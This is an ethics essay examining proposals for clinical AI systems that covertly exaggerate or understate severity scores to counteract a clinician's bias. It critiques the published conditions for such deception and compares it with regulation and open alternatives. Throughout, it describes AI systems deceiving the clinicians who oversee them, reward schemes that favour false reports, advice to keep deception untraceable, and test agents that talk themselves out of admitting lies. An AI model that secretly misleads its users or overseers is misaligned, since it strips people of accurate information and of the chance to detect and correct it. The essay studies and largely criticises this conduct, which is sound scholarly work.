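Necessity is a better argument for deceiving a biased clinician. Suppose a drunk friend wants to drive home and you tell him you can't find his keys, which are in your pocket. Many people would accept this lie because he might kill someone tonight, he is in no state to listen, and you can tell him the truth in the morning. A hospital is rarely in that position. It has known about the clinician's record for months, and it could require a second signature tomorrow.

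The hospital's case would be stronger in a remote clinic where he is the only doctor at night and nobody can review his decisions. If the system honestly reported a 7, he would then send the patient home untreated. Even so, the argument depends on the lack of alternatives, not on his having lost his authority, and it weakens once somebody has time to show him his record.

Secrecy can be easier on the clinician, as a defender might point out. A second signature could embarrass him and delay treatment, while the extra 2 points leave his reputation intact. But he can dispute an open restriction, ask for the evidence and show that he has improved, and he can't do any of that about an adjustment he doesn't know exists.

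In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) list the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy that an AI system brings to each group it affects, then ask whether any group could reasonably object to its use. They tried this method on Dora, an automated system that phones British patients for routine consultations, such as check-ups after cataract surgery. Despite the benefits to patients, their interim findings still included risks to clinicians, particularly to clinicians' autonomy, as something to evaluate further.

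Kaas and colleagues count an objection as reasonable if it comes from someone who wants an arrangement that others could also accept. The biased clinician's wish to keep undertreating people doesn't meet that standard, but he can reasonably object that the hospital could have corrected his decisions without lying to him.

### What a clinician's discretion is for

Hospitals let clinicians depart from a score because the score leaves things out. Suppose the system estimates a patient's severity at 7 from this morning's tests, but the clinician can see that she has improved since then and rightly takes off 2 points. Her severity is now 5, so she doesn't need treatment. If the system displays 9 to offset the clinician's bias, he takes off 2 points for the improvement and another 2 because of his bias, arrives at 5, and correctly sends her home.

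Adding a fixed 2 points therefore leaves room for his judgement, which is an advantage over letting the software decide. But a system designed to produce a particular decision may not. Suppose the developer rewards it whenever the clinician treats a patient with an estimate of 6 or more. If it learns that he takes off 4 points in total for patients who look this well, it will display at least 10 for her, offsetting his good observation as well as his bias, and he will treat her needlessly.

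Hospitals already steer clinicians in ways that don't have this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives examples of software that offers ready-made sets of orders, reminds doctors about cancer screening, or warns them about duplicate tests. Another example is software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low.

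These devices can also be defended as benefiting the patient, and the digoxin warning shows why they raise fewer worries about professional judgement. The warning gives the doctor a true and relevant fact when she needs it, and she can ignore it if she knows that another doctor has already ordered potassium for the patient. The false severity score gives the clinician no comparable fact to assess.

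### Who answers for the decision

People are normally responsible for what they knowingly do and for what they should have checked. A surgeon isn't to blame if the blood bank mislabelled a bag, but he is if he ignores the patient's reaction to the transfusion. Similarly, a clinician should examine his patient properly, but he has no reason to suspect that the system has changed its estimate. If the false score causes harm, most of the blame belongs to the developer who chose the adjustment and to any hospital that knowingly allowed it.

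Responsibility also includes preventing the next mistake, and covert compensation can make that harder. Once the system adds 2 points, the clinician's decisions no longer show a gap between groups. A hospital that looks only at those decisions might ask him to train junior doctors. He could sincerely teach them that this group of patients usually looks worse on the screen than at the bedside. The juniors see unadjusted scores, so those who believe him will send home patients who score 6 or 7.

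The American Medical Association requires doctors to report colleagues who are deficient in character. Swaminathan and Danks answer that reporting has proved difficult and ineffective against bias. That criticism is fair, and "character" poorly describes a habit the clinician doesn't know he has. But compensating for the bias also removes the pattern that might have led a colleague to speak to him. A hospital that allows compensation would have to act on its own records, since colleagues will see little evidence of the bias.

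### What the patient consents to

Swaminathan argues that compensating for the clinician's bias enhances the patient's autonomy. It can, because a patient the clinician wrongly sends home never gets to choose whether to have treatment. But the patient also needs to understand what she is choosing.

Suppose the treatment has unpleasant side effects. The patient at 7 would accept them if her severity were 8 or more, but otherwise she would rather wait a week. The system displays 9, and the clinician, who discounts its score as usual, correctly concludes that she is a 7. If he describes her condition in his own words, she can make an informed choice to wait. If he honestly reports that "the system puts you at 9", she consents to treatment she would otherwise have refused, because she believes her illness is more severe than it is.

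Swaminathan and Danks think a patient would presumably consent to the system deceiving her clinician if someone told her about it in advance. She might well, but that consent wouldn't by itself allow the system to mislead her.

The hospital could give the patient her true score separately, perhaps through an app, but she might then mention the 7 to her doctor, who would see a 9 and ask which was right. To keep the adjustment secret, the hospital would have to hide her score from her or show her the false one. So deceiving the clinician tends to involve deceiving the patient it is meant to help.

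### When the patient wants what looks like a mistake

A system can also mistake a patient's choice for her doctor's bias. Suppose the doctor sees 10 patients at severity 7 from each of two groups and offers treatment to all 20. Three patients in the first group decline because they would rather recover at home, while everyone in the second group accepts. A system that sees only who was treated could conclude from the totals, 7 out of 10 and 10 out of 10, that he undertreats the first group. If it raises that group's severity scores, he may press the next reluctant patient harder.

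Recording what the clinician offers as well as what patients accept would prevent this error, but refusals can also conceal his bias. If he thinks a patient is only a 5, he may describe the treatment half-heartedly, and she may decline because he doesn't seem to think she needs it. The hospital would also have to find out what he told her about the treatment.

Swaminathan concludes that when the affected person doesn't want what is objectively good for them, a system should follow their preference even if it is "incorrect". This seems right for an adult patient who understands her illness and refuses treatment. Raising her score to get her treated anyway would be paternalistic towards her.

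Swaminathan's own example is harder. A politician uses an AI system to analyse policy, and he shares the prejudices of the community he represents. If the system defers to the community, it helps the majority harm the minority they are prejudiced against. "The target" here is a group of people whose interests conflict, and a preference for harming someone else doesn't deserve the same respect as a patient's preference about her own body.

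### Later readers of the record

In one of Swaminathan's examples of a deceptive system, a doctor often dismisses rare conditions, so the system exaggerates the severity or frequency of symptoms in the patient's digital record to get him to test for them. This affects more than what one doctor sees on his screen, because other people may use that record for years.

A colleague could misjudge whether a treatment works. Suppose the record lists a patient's severity as 9 on Monday, when it is really 7. The clinician treats her, and on Thursday a colleague whose scores aren't adjusted sees her true score of 6. She seems to have improved by 3 points but has improved by only 1. The colleague might continue a drug that is barely helping.

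If the developer trains the next version of its software on the stored scores, that version may learn to estimate 9 for patients whose true severity is 7, even before it adds anything for a biased reader. Researchers who used the same records could conclude that this group arrives at hospital sicker than it does.

The system could avoid most of these errors by storing the true estimate and raising only the number on this clinician's screen, but he would discover the difference as soon as he opened the record.

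### Patients who need the same bed

False scores can also harm other patients when a hospital doesn't have enough beds. Suppose Tom, Amira and Lucy need beds, and their true severities are 8, 7 and 6, respectively. Only Amira belongs to the group that the clinician underrates. The hospital gives beds to the sickest first, so they should get beds in that order, but the actual order depends on who reads the scores.

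| Who sets the order | Amira's displayed score | Impression of Amira | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician | 7 | 5 | Tom, Lucy, Amira |
| The clinician | 9 | 7 | Tom, Amira, Lucy |
| An unbiased bed manager | 7 | 7 | Tom, Amira, Lucy |
| An unbiased bed manager | 9 | 9 | Amira, Tom, Lucy |

If the clinician sets the order, the false score of 9 gives Amira her proper place. Lucy drops behind her but has no grounds for complaint, because only the clinician's bias had put her ahead. But if a bed manager relies on that score, Amira goes ahead of Tom, who is sicker.

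Tom does have a complaint, and Amira's consent can't resolve it. The harm-to-others argument counted against the clinician because his decisions affect his patients. It also counts against the developer, whose adjustment affects Tom in the same way. Compensation that was safe for one patient in one consultation may be unsafe when several people share the scores.

### The FDA's test of independent review

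In the United States, the FDA oversees medical devices, including much medical software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, and it must support health professionals or give them recommendations. It must also be intended to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

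The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance of 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued on 6 January. For the last criterion, it recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software and which data they used. The software should also show relevant information about the patient and identify anything missing. The FDA adds that the inputs behind a recommendation should not omit material information, and that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient helps professionals.

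A clinician who sees a score of 9 can't review its basis if he doesn't know that 2 of the points come from his own record. Telling him would defeat the adjustment, so adjusting covertly seems to fail the last criterion, although the FDA doesn't discuss such a case.

It may fail other requirements as well. The clinician's past decisions are not obviously medical information about the patient. The FDA also requires that exempt software not be intended to "replace or direct" the professional's judgement, and a score chosen to produce one decision comes close to directing it. The FDA accepts sets of orders tailored to a clinician's preferences, but the clinician can see those and choose among them.

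The FDA won't exempt software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional probably won't have time to review its reasoning. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which grows when people have to act quickly. A hurried clinician would also be least likely to notice a false score, so covert compensation would be hardest to detect in the situations where the FDA most doubts that a doctor can check the software.

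Software that fails a criterion can still be legal, but it remains a medical device under FDA oversight, which can include review before the developer may sell it. That review might examine the adjustment, but it wouldn't give the clinician the information he lacks.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a more direct rule for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Developers, whom the Act calls providers, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those overseers must be able to:

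- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system.

The clinician can still override a false score, but he can't interpret the output correctly if he mistakes the 9 for the system's estimate. He would also have trouble detecting anomalies, since a real fault that raised scores by 2 points would look the same to him as the adjustment. And the adjustment works only if he trusts the number, but Article 14 requires an awareness of automation bias that might lead him to trust it less.

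A developer could reply that oversight is meant to protect health and fundamental rights, and that the extra 2 points protect patients from discrimination. That is a reason to correct the clinician's decisions. But Article 14 is meant to protect people by giving human overseers a proper understanding of the system, and the false score works by reducing that understanding.

The duties concern the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", so a hospital might try to meet the rule by appointing a second doctor who sees both numbers and can switch off the adjustment. This probably would not be enough, because Article 14 gives particular attention to systems that advise people on their decisions, and the clinician would still be deciding with a number he misunderstands.

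Hospitals also affect how well oversight works. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A clinician with five minutes for each patient may accept a score that he would question with twenty, even if the developer has warned him about relying on it too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also notes that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce.

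Article 14 doesn't yet apply to clinical software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Most clinical decision support falls under the later date, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, because European device law usually requires an outside body to assess it.

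A proposed reform of the medical device rules could change this by stopping the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, from applying directly to medical AI. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, opposes the change in its statement *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* and warns that it is uncertain how far the Commission would reintroduce those requirements through other rules. Its members test products for safety, so they have an interest in the outcome. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the European Parliament's health committee supports removing overlapping requirements but wants medical institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

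## Five proposed conditions for covert compensation

Swaminathan and Danks accept that covert compensation interferes with the user's autonomy, but ask when it is still permissible. They proposed five conditions in 2023 and revised them in 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A justified belief that the user's biases harm the affected person | Good evidence that the user's values harm someone, possibly the user |
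| Consent | A justified belief that the affected person would consent if told in advance | A justified belief that a reasonable person in that position would consent if told in advance |
| Goal | The moral goal is realistic | The goal is realistic and has significantly more moral weight than the user's own goal |
| Amount | As little deception as the goal requires | As little compensation as the goal requires |
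| Side effects | The system seeks to minimise them | The system actively minimises them |
| Status of the list | Necessary and sufficient | Sufficient only |

In the 2023 version, Swaminathan and Danks described the conditions as both necessary and sufficient, so a developer who failed any of them was not allowed to compensate. In the 2024 version, they claim only that the conditions are sufficient and allow that compensation might be permissible in other circumstances. This is easier to defend, but failing a condition no longer rules out compensation. A developer who can't show that patients would consent might still justify the adjustment another way. Outside the list, Swaminathan and Danks also write in the 2024 paper that one shouldn't deceive or compensate if there is another way to reach the moral goal.

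The conditions give different results for the racially biased clinician, the surgeon who likes interesting operations, and the politician in Swaminathan's thesis, whose constituents share his prejudices.

### Evidence of harm

The developer can look for evidence of bias in the clinician's past decisions and his patients' records, but measures those decisions against the system's estimates. Suppose the estimates are 2 points too high for one group, and the clinician has learned to subtract 2 points. A patient with a true severity of 5 gets an estimate of 7, and he correctly sends her home. To the developer, he seems to undertreat this group. If the system then adds 2 points and displays 9, he takes her severity to be 7 and treats her needlessly.

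Swaminathan and Danks acknowledge that many AI systems are at least as biased as people, but their first condition doesn't require anyone other than the developer to check the evidence. The developer would rather find a fault in the user than in its own product. The break-even share of biased clinicians indicates how sure the developer should be, but it doesn't remove that preference.

In the surgeon's case, the developer would have to show that her patients at 5 did worse than similar patients who had no operation. A list of early operations isn't enough, because her results might be excellent.

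There is no severity score to compare the politician's decisions with, and the evidence of harm depends on whether the developer counts the majority's interests or the minority's.

### Consent from the person who benefits

The second condition concerns the consent of the person who benefits. Swaminathan states in a footnote that this person, the "target", is not the person the system deceives. In the case of the clinician's system, the target is the patient.

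Consent normally works because the person giving it gives up a claim of their own. A person can consent to her own surgery but not to her brother's. Similarly, the patient's consent to the false score can remove her own objection to care that depends on a deception, but not the clinician's objection that someone falsified the evidence he uses. The condition fits Ana's case better because she is both the person deceived and the person who benefits, although hypothetical consent has its own limits.

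Swaminathan suggests two tests of whether a patient would consent. The action should fit her stated preferences, and the risk should be minimal and no greater than risks she has accepted before. Neither test is about deception. A patient who has accepted the same drug three times has shown she is willing to take it, but not that she wants software to mislead her doctor.

The word "reasonable" also makes a large difference. If the politician's constituents count as the affected people, the 2023 version forbids compensation, because they would refuse to let a system work against prejudices they share. The later wording lets a developer disregard their refusal by deciding that a reasonable constituent would agree, so the outcome depends on the developer's idea of a reasonable person. In the thesis, Swaminathan sides with the community's preference but also uses the later wording.

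### Surveys on acceptable deception

A developer who believes that people would consent might try to support that belief by asking them. Researchers have run several relevant surveys, but none describes a system that secretly corrects a professional's bias.

In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) asked 424 American participants how permissible it was for an agent to deceive someone. Some participants were in roughly the patient's position, imagining that they benefited when the agent deceived someone else. Others imagined being deceived for someone else's benefit, and a third group judged as outsiders. The deceiver was either a human or an AI system working as a secretary, marketing expert, lawyer or spokesperson. Participants' judgments did not differ significantly between the three positions or between human and AI deceivers.

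This gives some reason to doubt that patients would be much keener on such deception than clinicians. But in one story the marketing system exploits customers' mistaken belief that a quarter is more than a third, rather than correcting it. The sample was also unusual, since only 424 of the 810 people recruited passed the attention checks and finished the survey, and Sarkadi and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They also found that participants held the beneficiary about half a point less responsible, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the deceiver was an AI. A hospital might therefore receive less blame for using an AI to mislead the clinician than for asking a nurse to do it.

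Swaminathan cites Mao, Hu and Kim's *When AI Doctors Lie About Diagnosis* (2024) as evidence that patients accept some deception for their own good. In that study, laypeople judged a doctor who told a patient the whole truth about a diagnosis, or told a partial or full lie to spare the patient distress. They accepted the partial lie about as readily as the truth and found the full lie least acceptable. They found a full lie more acceptable from an AI doctor than from a human one. Swaminathan reports this last result but not that full lies were the least acceptable overall. The doctor in the study lied to the same person the lie was meant to protect, so the results are weak evidence about lying to a clinician.

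People's reactions also seem to depend on what a machine hides. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), 498 participants each read one of three stories and rated the robot's behaviour from −100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve). The average rating was +22.7 for a robot that lied to an elderly woman about her dead husband, −39.3 for one that pretended to feel pain, and −74.6 for a housekeeping robot that secretly recorded people. Most participants who read about the recording thought someone else was also being deceptive, usually the property's owner or manager.

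Covert compensation resembles both the kind lie and the secret recording. The false score is meant to help the patient, but the system also builds a record of the clinician's weaknesses while appearing only to report on patients. People might approve more if a survey described only the false score than if it also mentioned the record.

*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) reports the survey closest to the case of lying to a colleague. About 150 participants imagined two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, a teammate falsely reports that an area is clear so that the other will search elsewhere. Most participants either supported or opposed this lie, and their answers changed little if the deceived teammate would later find out. In another scenario, a teammate gives a false but simpler explanation of a route. More participants accepted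 this lie, but support fell if the deceived teammate would later find out, unless that teammate was a robot.

These results don't justify confidence that any particular patient would consent. Opinion was divided even in the earthquake scenario, where a lie could help the team save lives.

### Weighing the two goals

The 2024 version requires the shared goal to have significantly more moral weight than the user's own. This improves on the 2023 version because it protects users who have respectable reasons to disagree with the developer. The doctor who treats patients early, for example, does so because she gives more weight to relieving pain. Under the 2023 wording, a developer could call this a bias and point to the side effects her patients suffer. The developer would have to show, under the 2024 wording, that keeping to the threshold matters much more than relieving pain.

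The surgeon's case meets the condition, since accurate diagnosis clearly matters more than her interest in unusual operations. The clinician's case is harder. He accepts the threshold of 6 and wants equally ill patients to receive equal treatment, so he already has the goal the developer wants to promote. A goal can't outweigh itself, so his case fails the condition if we read it literally, even though a biased clinician was the original example.

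One could fix the condition by comparing the shared goal with the result of the user's biased decisions, which is less treatment for one group of patients. That gives the right answer, but it means judging the user by the results of his decisions rather than by his values.

One of the politician's goals is to represent the people who elected him, and that goal has considerable moral weight even when those people are prejudiced. A developer who decides that another goal matters significantly more, and secretly adjusts the politician's analyses, takes a political decision away from an elected representative. Voters can remove the politician, but they wouldn't know about the developer's influence.

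### How little is minimal?

For the clinician, the smallest effective adjustment is to display 8 for patients who score 6 or 7 and report every other score honestly. He then takes off 2 points and still treats everyone who needs treatment. Adding 2 points to every score in the group would make more of the displayed scores false, and some would be further from the true score.

But with the smaller adjustment, patients at 6, 7 and 8 all appear as 8, so he judges them all to be 6 and can't tell which is sickest. Adding 2 points to each score preserves the differences between them. Using as little compensation as possible can therefore conflict with minimising its side effects, and the conditions don't specify which the developer should prefer.

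Swaminathan's thesis includes a simple model of how a system could put the framework into practice. A clinician always prescribes too little treatment, and the system can understate the patient's condition, leave it alone or exaggerate it. The system receives 2 points if its compensation gets the patient the right treatment, loses 1 point if it doesn't, and receives 0 if it leaves the condition alone. If p is the chance that a false report succeeds, its expected reward is

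2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

This is positive whenever p is greater than 1/3. If false reports succeed 40% of the time, then over 100 patients the system gains 80 points from its 40 successes and loses 60 points from its 60 failures. It finishes 20 points ahead of an honest system, although it has misled the clinician 60 times without getting the patient the right treatment.

Swaminathan chose these numbers so that the system would keep trying rather than settle for non-interference. That is hard to reconcile with her condition that the system should deceive as little as possible. One sentence in the thesis gives non-interference a penalty of 1 point, although the formula uses 0. With that penalty, a false report would be worthwhile if it had any chance of success.

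The rewards also don't depend on the size of the falsehood or whether it was necessary. Displaying 8 or 10 for a patient at 7 earns the same 2 points if the clinician treats her. The clinician would treat a patient at 8 after an honest report, which earns nothing. Displaying 9 for her instead could earn 2 points for the same treatment, unless the developer checks whether the false report made a difference.

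A developer could require more certainty by raising the penalty for failure. With a reward of 2, a penalty of 18 would make false reports worthwhile only if they succeeded more than 90% of the time. A better scheme would reward the right treatment however it came about and charge the system for misreporting. Suppose every right outcome earns 2 points, every wrong one loses 1, and each false report costs a further d points. If an honest report leads to the right treatment with probability h, a false report is worthwhile only if

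p − h > d/3.

With d = 1, a false report would have to raise the chance of the right treatment by more than 33 percentage points. To choose d, the developer still has to judge how bad it is to deceive the clinician, but at least that judgement is explicit.

Swaminathan shows mathematically that the system in her model learns to exaggerate almost every time. But the model assumes that exaggeration always works on the clinician, so the result is unsurprising. The result also doesn't test the conditions about evidence, consent or side effects.

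### Side effects and an imagined hearing

The last condition requires the system to limit the harm its compensation does, but no system could foresee every way people might use the false information. If the system displays a 5 as a 3, the surgeon might avoid an unnecessary operation but also cancel a follow-up appointment that the patient needs. The politician might quote a false analysis in a speech, and other legislators could rely on it when they vote.

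Swaminathan and Danks suggest that the system check the last two conditions by analysing whether it could defend its output before a body of reasonable people, such as a professional association or a court. This could expose a weak justification, but no such body actually reviews the output, so the system is assessing its own defence.

Recent tests of AI agents suggest that such a judge may be unreliable, since a system that gains from a false report may also find a way to approve it. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acted for people who had private preferences, such as avoiding someone called Bob. One agent reasoned that a claim it was considering would contradict the evidence, but later concluded that the claim was "not a lie". Of 86 agents that acknowledged a problem of this kind, only 9 stood by the acknowledgement. Telling agents never to lie on the user's behalf did not lower the rate of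 false claims. However, these agents were not making clinical decisions, and some models deceived less than others.

A real hearing would be better, but the thesis makes one difficult. Swaminathan advises keeping any deceptive elements subtle and untraceable to the system, so that users don't lose trust. A court can't examine an adjustment that nobody can trace. She may mean only that the user shouldn't be able to trace it, in which case the hospital could keep a private log for inspectors. But courts and professional bodies usually act on complaints, and the clinician has the clearest reason to complain. If he never learns of the adjustment, perhaps nobody will ask for the log.

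### When the user pushes back

Swaminathan and Danks warn of an escalating loop in which user and system push harder and harder against each other. A clinician who merely misreads scores has little reason to start this loop, because the patients he treats turn out to be as ill as he thought. But a clinician who has decided that this group exaggerates its symptoms notices that he is treating more of these patients than he thinks right, and starts to take more off their scores.

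The table shows what happens to a patient with a true severity of 7, on a scale that ends at 10, if the system tries to keep his impression accurate.

| Points he takes off | Display | His impression | Does he treat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 7 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | No |

When he takes off 4 points, the system has to display 10 for every patient in the group who needs treatment, so he can no longer distinguish a 6 from a 10. When he takes off 5, he treats none of them, because he reads even a 10 as a 5. If the system had reported the true scores and he had kept taking off 2 points, only the patients at 6 and 7 would have gone untreated. The compensation therefore harms the sickest patients, whom he would have treated without it.

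The conditions don't prevent this if the developer checks them only once. Each increase is the minimum needed to achieve the goal at that point, so the system could satisfy the fourth condition until it reached the end of the scale. The goal wouldn't become unrealistic until then.

Compensation can be much harder to stop than to start. The thesis recommends that the system carefully reduce its deception to escape the loop. But if the clinician is subtracting 4 points, reducing the displayed score from 10 to 9 lowers his impression to 5, and the patient goes untreated. He might eventually trust the scores again, but patients would be harmed in the meantime.

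The surgeon could push the system to the other end of the scale. If she adds 6 points to every score, she will operate on a patient whose displayed score is 0, and the system can't display a lower score.

### Discovery and loss of trust

A user might discover the adjustment before the scale runs out. Swaminathan and Danks expect some users to see the adjustment as a betrayal and disregard the system entirely. The thesis compares this reaction to a grim trigger, a strategy in repeated games in which one betrayal ends cooperation for good.

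The loss can spread beyond the user whose scores were false. Suppose that compensating for one clinician prevents 2 missed treatments a week, or about 100 in a year, before he finds out and tells 20 colleagues. If each of them then trusts the system less and misses one extra treatment a month, the extra misses cancel the year's benefit in a little over five months. The system may have always given the colleagues its true scores, but they have no easy way to confirm it.

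An experiment supports the worry that the possibility of deception also reduces trust in honest systems. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied well-meant deception by external human-machine interfaces, which automated vehicles use to communicate with people around them. Participants who knew that deception was possible trusted the interface significantly less than those who didn't, whether or not the interface deceived them. The experiment didn't include professionals who work with a system every day. Their trust might recover with experience, or they might have more reason to resent the deception.

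Users might also begin to deceive the system. Swaminathan and Danks note that people already change their behaviour to get the results they want from recommender systems. The surgeon could enter worse symptoms for a patient whose estimate would otherwise be 5, so that the system estimates 7. The system subtracts its usual 2 points and displays 5. She treats that as a 7 and operates. The record shows an operation on a patient with an estimate of 7, which looks like a correct decision, so the developer loses the evidence that the first condition requires.

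Judging by people's views on personal assistants, few would strongly condemn the surgeon for misleading a machine. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), lying to an AI assistant about one's preferences to get different recommendations received an average rating of 3.89, on a scale where 4 to 7 counts as acceptable. The surgeon's lie is worse, though, because it puts a false symptom in a patient's record.

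### What Swaminathan and Danks can answer

Swaminathan and Danks could reply that some of these objections are too demanding for a short list. The thesis describes the conditions as a checklist for an ethically sensitive developer, who still has to use judgement. Doctors manage to apply other medical rules that contain words as vague as "reasonable" and "significantly". That is a fair defence of the wording, but colleagues and courts can review a doctor's judgement, and a developer who compensates covertly usually escapes such review.

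They can also point out that honesty may harm other people. As they note, respect for autonomy doesn't automatically take precedence in biomedical ethics over the duty to benefit others. If a developer refuses to adjust a score and the clinician sends home a patient whose score is 7, the patient bears the consequences of the developer's scruples. This is a powerful reply to anyone who thinks the clinician's autonomy settles the matter. But like the argument from necessity, it justifies deceiving the clinician only if no honest way of protecting the patient works.

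Another reply is that adaptive systems will compensate whether or not anyone approves, so having conditions is better than having none. But the developer chooses the reward and decides whether the system may vary its reports, so the developer is still responsible for the resulting compensation.

Swaminathan and Danks also cite research in which deception helped the person deceived. For example, robots that pretend to make mistakes can encourage pupils to correct them and learn more. In the thesis, compensation is similarly meant to make the user a better decision-maker. But unlike a pupil who practises the skill she is meant to learn by correcting a robot, the clinician gets no practice at reading an unadjusted score.

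A more serious difficulty arises because Swaminathan concedes in the thesis that if a user is unaware of their bias but open to learning, the system can often work transparently, apart from rare lapses. The clinician who would disown his habit if he knew of it is such a user. Covert compensation usually involves more deception than the goal requires in his case, so it fails the fourth condition. The clinician who stands by his prejudice is less likely to respond to openness, which makes deception easier to defend as necessary. But he would refuse the adjustment if asked, so the developer can't claim to be helping him act on his own values.

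## Correcting biased decisions openly

The case for misleading a biased clinician depends on the factual claim that honest methods would leave his patients untreated. A hospital can honestly try to change how he decides, by showing him evidence or prompting him, or it can openly take away some of his control over the decision. Even if he ignores every prompt, a colleague can still treat his patients, so anyone defending secrecy has to show that both approaches would fail.

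### Prompts about particular patients

Cancer doctors, who have a bias much like the clinician's, tend to overestimate how long their patients will live. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, cite evidence that oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months. This is one reason most people with cancer die without a recorded "serious illness conversation", a structured talk about their prognosis and what they want from treatment.

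Manz and colleagues tried to correct for this openly at nine clinics in Pennsylvania. A program estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email that compared their recent number of conversations with their colleagues' numbers and linked to a list of up to six high-risk patients with appointments the following week. Clinicians also received a text message on the morning of each appointment, unless they had ticked a box to decline it. Nobody altered an estimate, and clinicians were free to ignore the prompts.

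The researchers randomized when each group of clinics started receiving the prompts. The trial ran for 20 weeks in 2019, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. The share of appointments with high-risk patients that led to a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% before the prompts to 15.2% afterwards. The rate also rose by nearly 2 percentage points among patients whom the program had not flagged. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians got used to thinking about mortality risk. If so, they learned something they could apply to other patients, which they could not have done if the program had secretly raised the scores instead.

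The effect of the prompts lasted. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 weeks of data on 20,506 patients. Conversations took place at 13.5% of high-risk appointments with the prompts and 3.4% without them. The odds of a conversation rose about 4.5-fold, or 2.6-fold after adjustment for clinic and time period. Every clinic had the prompts by week 17, so the later weeks have no comparison group. With the prompts, fewer of the patients who died had received cancer drugs in their last 14 days (7.5%, compared with 10.4%), but other measures of end-of-life care did not change significantly. The study did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

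The result most relevant to the clinician is that conversations with patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, rose from 0.9% to 5.2% of appointments. This was a larger relative increase than for other patients. Manz and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have counteracted biases that had led clinicians to have fewer conversations with these patients. This was one of several subgroup comparisons, and it doesn't show why clinicians had neglected these patients. But it gives some reason to think that an honest prompt, identical for every group, can help neglected patients the most.

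Even with the prompts, about 85% of high-risk appointments led to no recorded conversation, which someone could use to argue for secrecy. But bias probably doesn't explain all of these cases. Oncologists may record conversations in places the researchers didn't search, and they are short of time, which a falsely raised risk estimate would not change.

It also matters which part of the prompts worked. All the clinicians had received weekly comparisons with their colleagues for about a year before the first trial, and their rate was still low. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) tested such comparisons separately, with 163 clinicians and 4,450 high-risk patients. Every clinician received text reminders about particular patients, and randomly selected teams also received the comparisons. Within six months,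 11.2% of patients had a recorded conversation with the reminders alone and 11.5% with the comparisons added. Sending patients a short questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation also made no difference by itself. Adding both the comparisons and the questionnaire raised the rate to 14.1%, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

A reminder about today's patient therefore seems to have more effect than a report on a clinician's overall past performance. Openness also did not deter clinicians, since only 4 of the 167 who were eligible for the trial by Takvorian and colleagues declined to take part.

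### Reports on a clinician's own disparities

The comparisons in those trials pooled all of a clinician's patients. A biased clinician needs to know how his treatment differs between groups of patients, and the main trial of reports that show this had disappointing results.

*Cultural competency training and performance reports to improve diabetes care* (Sequist, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2010) studied 124 primary care clinicians at eight health centres in Massachusetts. One group received training in caring for patients from different backgrounds, along with monthly reports comparing the results of their Black and white diabetic patients. After a year, 63% of this group acknowledged racial disparities among their own patients, compared with 43% of the control group. But blood sugar was under control in 48% of their Black patients, which was not significantly different from 45% in the control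 group, and cholesterol and blood pressure did not improve significantly either.

This is good evidence that making doctors aware of a disparity may not be enough to reduce it, but weaker evidence about the clinician with the severity scores. A patient's blood sugar depends on months of diet and medication as well as on the doctor, whereas the clinician alone decides whether to treat the patient at 7. A monthly report on blood sugar also gives a doctor little idea of what to do differently with the next patient. If the hospital tells the clinician that he reads one group 2 points too low, he knows what to correct, although nobody has tested whether he would correct it.

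Researchers have rarely tried anything similar. *Exploring equity in audit and feedback trials* (Ladak, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examined 271 randomised trials, published up to 2020, that gave health professionals measurements of their own performance. Only three explicitly reported how they had built equity into the feedback. Two broke down patients' data by factors such as age, sex or smoking, and the third included a discussion of social barriers. The review behind this analysis excluded trials that measured only patients' health, so it may have missed some studies like that of Sequist and colleagues.

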